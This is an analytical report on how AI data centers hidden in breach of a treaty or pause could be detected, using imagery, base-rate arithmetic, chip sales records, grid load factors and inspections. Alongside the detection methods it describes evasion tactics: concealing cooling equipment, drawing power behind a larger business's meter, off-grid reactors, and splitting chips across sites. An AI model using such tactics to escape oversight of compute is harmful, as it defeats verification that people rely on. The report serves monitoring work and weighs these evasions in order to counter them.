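Analysts know of no hidden AI data centers, so they have to use assumptions to calculate the chance of finding one. That chance depends heavily on the size of the site.

### Detectability by size

Koopmanschap and Barten rated three ways of searching at four facility sizes, given here in H100-equivalents.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
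|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, no concealment | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aerial images, no concealment | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Power records, no concealment | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
| Any of the three, active concealment | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Unconcealed sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW, are rated mostly detectable, but detection becomes much harder below that size. If the owner actively hides the site, undetected facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. These ratings are judgements, not measured detection rates, and the 10,000 figure is based on one analysis, Clymer's classifier test.

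The sharp fall is due to the cooling equipment. Large arrays of cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 1 MW site can use air-cooled chillers, and about 202,000 US commercial buildings have central chillers, according to EIA (2023), a survey by the US Energy Information Administration. A 100 kW site fits in a 12 m shipping container and can use packaged air-conditioning units, which about 2.6 million commercial buildings have.

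Koopmanschap and Barten treat cooling towers at 10 MW sites as suspicious because the building needs only about 2,000 square metres, and small commercial buildings rarely have towers. They draw on EIA's *Cooling towers in commercial buildings* (2024), which found towers at about 43% of US commercial buildings with more than 18,500 square metres of floor space and about 3% of smaller ones.

Most cooling towers are on the smaller buildings, even though a much lower percentage of those buildings have one. Of the roughly 49,000 larger buildings, 43% have a tower, or about 21,000. Of the nearly 5.9 million smaller buildings, 3% do, or about 176,000.

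The survey also counts floor space on every storey, while a satellite image mainly shows the roof. A ten-storey office block with a 2,000 square metre roof has about 20,000 square metres of floor space, which puts it in the size group where cooling towers are common. An analyst would have to estimate the building's height, perhaps from its shadow, before treating its cooling towers as suspicious.

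However, a 10 MW site's towers should be larger than most. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tall arrays on the ground, unlike the small units on many commercial roofs. The published survey figures don't show how many small buildings have such arrays. EIA withheld the answers for individual buildings because a cooling tower is visible from outside and could reveal which building it is.

The 10,000 figure will also change as chips improve, because cooling equipment indicates a site's power use, not its computing capacity. Epoch AI's projection for Google's fifth building in Omaha implies about 5,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt. By mid-2028, a site with 10 MW of IT power could hold about 50,000 H100-equivalents without looking any different from the air.

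### One hidden site among 200,000 buildings

Even a good detector produces mostly false leads when its target is rare. Suppose a country has 200,000 large buildings, one of which is a hidden data center, and software flags 90% of hidden data centers and 1% of other buildings. These rates are illustrative, but the number of buildings is realistic for the United States, where the EIA counts about 142,000 commercial buildings with more than 9,300 square metres of floor space, not including factories.

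The chance that a flagged building is the hidden site is:

Chance that a flag is right = hidden sites × detection rate ÷ (hidden sites × detection rate + other buildings × false-alarm rate)

= 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 2,000) ≈ 1 in 2,200

The software would flag about 2,000 ordinary buildings whether or not the hidden site existed. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, because only one flag in 2,000 would still be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave 200 false leads and make each flag about ten times more likely to be correct.

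A second kind of evidence could have the same effect. The table assumes that each new test also catches 90% of hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings, and that its errors are unrelated to those of the earlier tests.

| Tests passed | Chance the hidden site remains | Ordinary buildings remaining | Chance that a remaining building is the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 90% | 2,000 | 1 in 2,200 |
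| Images and a second test | 81% | 20 | 1 in 26 |
| Images and two more tests | 73% | 0.2 on average | About 4 in 5 |

Each additional test also increases the chance of missing the hidden site. With only 20 false leads left after the second test, inspectors could visit them all and skip the third.

In practice, the same buildings often fool both tests. If the second test looks for steady electricity use, it will pass computer chip factories and cold stores, which the first may already have flagged for their cooling equipment. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 false leads are such buildings. All 200 would pass, along with 18 of the other 1,800. The chance that a given remaining building is the hidden site would then be about 1 in 270, rather than 1 in 26. A sharper photograph may be no more independent, because chillers under a roof are hidden at any resolution.

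A tip can help more than a second sensor, because it reduces the number of buildings to check. Suppose an informant places the site in a county with 40 large buildings, and such informants are right half the time. The software would wrongly flag 0.4 buildings there on average and have a 45% chance of correctly flagging the site, so a flag there would be right slightly more than half the time. Such tips could come from the whistleblowers and intelligence officers that Baker and colleagues favour.

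### A search for missile sites

In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) studied an area of about 90,000 square kilometres in southeastern China that contained 16 known missile sites. They calculate that a detector with 99% accuracy could make 88,000 errors in an area of 10,000 square kilometres, because it has to judge millions of small overlapping image tiles.

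An earlier search of the same region grouped neighbouring detections into about 2,100 candidates. People checked them in about 42 minutes on average, 81 times faster than searching the whole area by eye. The search also found two sites missing from the original list, so the method could find unknown sites too.

Cannaday and colleagues then used a better neural network, which reduced the candidates to 354 and still found all 16 sites. They also trained software to recognise launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles. Combining these detections cut errors by more than 85% without missing any of the sites. If that reduction applies to the 338 false candidates, about 50 would remain.

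Data centers would be harder to find than missile sites, which have a distinctive layout. The software also learned from 101 other missile sites in the same country. People needed just over a second to check each candidate, whereas an analyst might spend an hour comparing a possible data center with permits and older images. At that rate, checking 2,000 false leads would take one person about a year of work. The extra detections of launch pads and vehicles also came from images, so a similar method would fail for a data center if the owner had covered the equipment.

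### Repeated looks

Taking more pictures seems an obvious way to find a disguised site. *Functional Map of the World* (2017), a dataset of more than a million satellite images, includes pictures of the same places on different dates, partly because it can be difficult or impossible to tell what a place is for from one overhead image.

Suppose software has a 30% chance of recognising a hidden site in any one image. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one hit in ten images is:

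1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

But the false alarms accumulate too. With a 1% false-alarm rate per image, the share of ordinary buildings flagged at least once is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

In the country with 200,000 large buildings, that means about 19,000 false leads, compared with 2,000 from a single image. The search is now much more likely to flag the hidden site, but each flag is less credible. Requiring more than one hit makes each flag more credible but also makes the search more likely to miss the site.

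| Hits required in ten images | Chance of flagging the hidden site | Ordinary buildings flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 19,100 | 1 in 19,700 |
| 2 | 85% | 850 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 62% | 23 | 1 in 38 |

The three-hit rule works as well as calculated only if the software's errors are independent from one picture to the next. A bitcoin mine has the same cooling equipment in every picture, so the software could repeatedly mistake it for an AI data center. If the software misidentifies the same 1% of ordinary buildings every time, all 2,000 stay on the list however many hits the rule requires.

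Likewise, if the owner has disguised the site by enclosing the chillers and generators, ten pictures of the enclosure may contain no more information than one. In the worst case, either all the looks find the site or none do, so the chance of finding it stays at 30%.

The chance that ten images reveal a disguised site may be somewhere between 30% and 97%. Suppose half of all disguises never fail, while the other half fail in 60% of images. The average chance per image is still 30%, but ten images would reveal almost all of the sites in the second group and none in the first, or about 50% of all sites. Taking more images could not raise the total above 50%.

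More images are worth buying when they might show something new. A picture from the construction period may show foundations that the roof later covers, and one from a cold morning may show vapour above a vent. The free archive can hold dozens of clear images of a two-year build, but the calculation should not treat thirty pictures of the same finished roof as thirty independent chances to detect the site.

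### What automation improves

Automation improves speed and coverage. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes a system that searched 119,000 square kilometres in two hours and detected 3,200 fracking wells. At that rate, searching an area the size of France would take about nine hours. More processors can make the search faster, and a team could repeat it every month without hiring hundreds of analysts.

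Software can also date changes across a whole country. *Global Renewables Watch* gives construction dates for solar and wind sites going back to October 2017. Construction dates would help a search for data centers by ruling out old buildings. In the United States, about 9% of the commercial buildings standing in 2018 were built in 2010 or later, or roughly 1% per year. If large buildings go up at the same rate, only about 6,000 of the 200,000 would be less than three years old. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce 60 false leads among them, and about one flag in 68 would be correct.

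This improvement needs no new sensor, but it works only if the owner has built something recently. The first step would remove an old factory full of new chips from the list.

Faster software alone does not solve the problem of lookalikes. *Global Renewables Watch* notes that filtering out false positives takes substantial work even for solar panels and wind turbines. To tell a disguised data center from a similar industrial building, investigators need evidence that the disguise does not affect, such as electricity records, chips that are unaccounted for or a site visit.

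### Why uncovered does not mean hidden

Epoch AI's list shows how much of the world's AI computing a dedicated team can locate when most owners aren't hiding. Its estimated coverage on December 3, 2026 is 46% of deployed capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That leaves 54% uncovered, or plausibly anywhere from 21% to 70%. Epoch AI gets the total deployed capacity from its data on chip sales.

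Most of the capacity missing from the list is probably in ordinary data centers, because the list is weighted toward large, recent and well-publicised sites. It may omit an older building that contains new chips, or a 40 MW site that is well known to its neighbours and its electricity company.

Using an earlier version of the data, Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 that Epoch AI had located the sites of 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. The newer figure measures computing capacity instead of chips, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, much of the increase probably came from researching more sites, not from uncovering secret ones.

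The uncovered share is also far too large to show whether a hidden site exists. The sites on Epoch AI's list have 15.1 GW of IT power. If the remaining sites have similar computing capacity per megawatt, they have about 18 GW (4 to 35 GW across the confidence interval). A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs only about 130 MW, according to Scher and Thiergart, which is less than 1% of 18 GW. Even if Epoch AI covered 99% of the world's capacity, the remaining 1% would be enough for two such clusters.

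### Chip records

Sales records can show whether enough chips are unaccounted for to fill a hidden site, but not where the site is. Of the roughly 4.5 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has not traced to a particular company, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

The first buyer may not keep the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's computing capacity. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate is inferred rather than documented.

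C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. At roughly $30,000 per chip, that is fewer than 500 chips, a tiny fraction of the smuggling estimate.

A buyer could install smuggled chips in a well-known Chinese data center rather than a hidden building. But an inspector who relies only on American sales records, even complete ones, could wrongly conclude that no chips are available for a secret site.

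### Power records

Electricity records can reveal a site that looks ordinary from above. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) examined how well these records would reveal hidden groups of as few as 16 H100s in the United States. With cooling, a group of 16 uses about 26 kW, roughly the same as 20 homes, and would be too small to find in images.

Parshall's test uses the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5 because it closes at night, while computers training an AI model run around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9, a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. This is similar to the 1% assumed for the second test in the example of 200,000 buildings. The sample was not nationally representative, though, and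 factories with steady loads would raise the rate.

Utilities have already found hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year, at roughly 4,000 sites that each used 20 to 40 kW by Parshall's estimate. The utility, BC Hydro, looked for differences between the power entering parts of its network and the total on customers' meters. It eventually cut the thefts by more than 80%.

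An owner could avoid this test by putting the computers behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the business must use at least five times as much power as the hidden computers, because a bigger increase would be noticeable. Only about fifty US industrial sites, including refineries, steel mills and chemical plants, are large enough to hide 20,000 H100s, which would use about 32 MW. Inspectors could visit all of them, which would be far easier than checking 2,000 false leads from satellite images.

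That small number depends on the five-to-one rule and on a treaty that already covers known data centers and bitcoin mines. Parshall also excludes off-grid power production. Scher and Thiergart point out that some naval reactors produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government might be able to power 100,000 H100s without the grid. The method also assumes trustworthy electricity records, which a government hiding a site is unlikely to provide.

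### Inspections

Random inspections work best against an owner who has split the chips among many sites. The approximate number of visits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is:

Visits = possible locations × (1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of hidden sites))

Parshall estimates that 131 groups of 16 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations within two years. About 235,000 US sites use enough power to hide one of these groups. The formula gives about 5,300 visits over two years, or fewer than 3,000 a year. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

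With only one hidden site, the same formula gives about 223,000 visits. Splitting up the chips therefore makes each site harder to photograph but random inspections much more effective. It also gives the owner more accomplices to manage, including repair technicians.

These figures assume that inspectors always recognise the computers when they visit. The number of visits also rises, to about 6,700 a year, if Parshall allows the owner to choose hosts much larger than necessary.

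Evidence found at one site might lead inspectors to the rest of the network, according to *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to advanced AI development. The paper adds that an owner could make this difficult by disguising the network traffic.

Inspectors can also use images to choose which buildings to visit. In the example with one hidden site among 200,000 buildings, 2,000 random visits would have a 1% chance of finding it. If inspectors instead visited the 2,000 or so buildings flagged by the software, the chance would be 90%. But if a disguise reduced the software's detection rate to 30%, the chance would also fall to 30%.

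Whether that is enough to deter an owner depends on the stakes. In Parshall's model, a rational owner cheats if:

Chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

At a 30% chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than 2.3 times the gain to deter cheating. At 90%, a penalty one-ninth as large as the gain is enough. A government that expected a decisive advantage from AI might accept even a high risk of being caught.

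The detection rate also determines how much reassurance a government can take from a search that finds nothing. Suppose officials initially think there is a 50% chance that another country has a hidden site, and inspectors then clear every flagged building. The chance falls to about 9% if the software detects 90% of such sites, but only to about 41% if the disguise has cut the detection rate to 30%.
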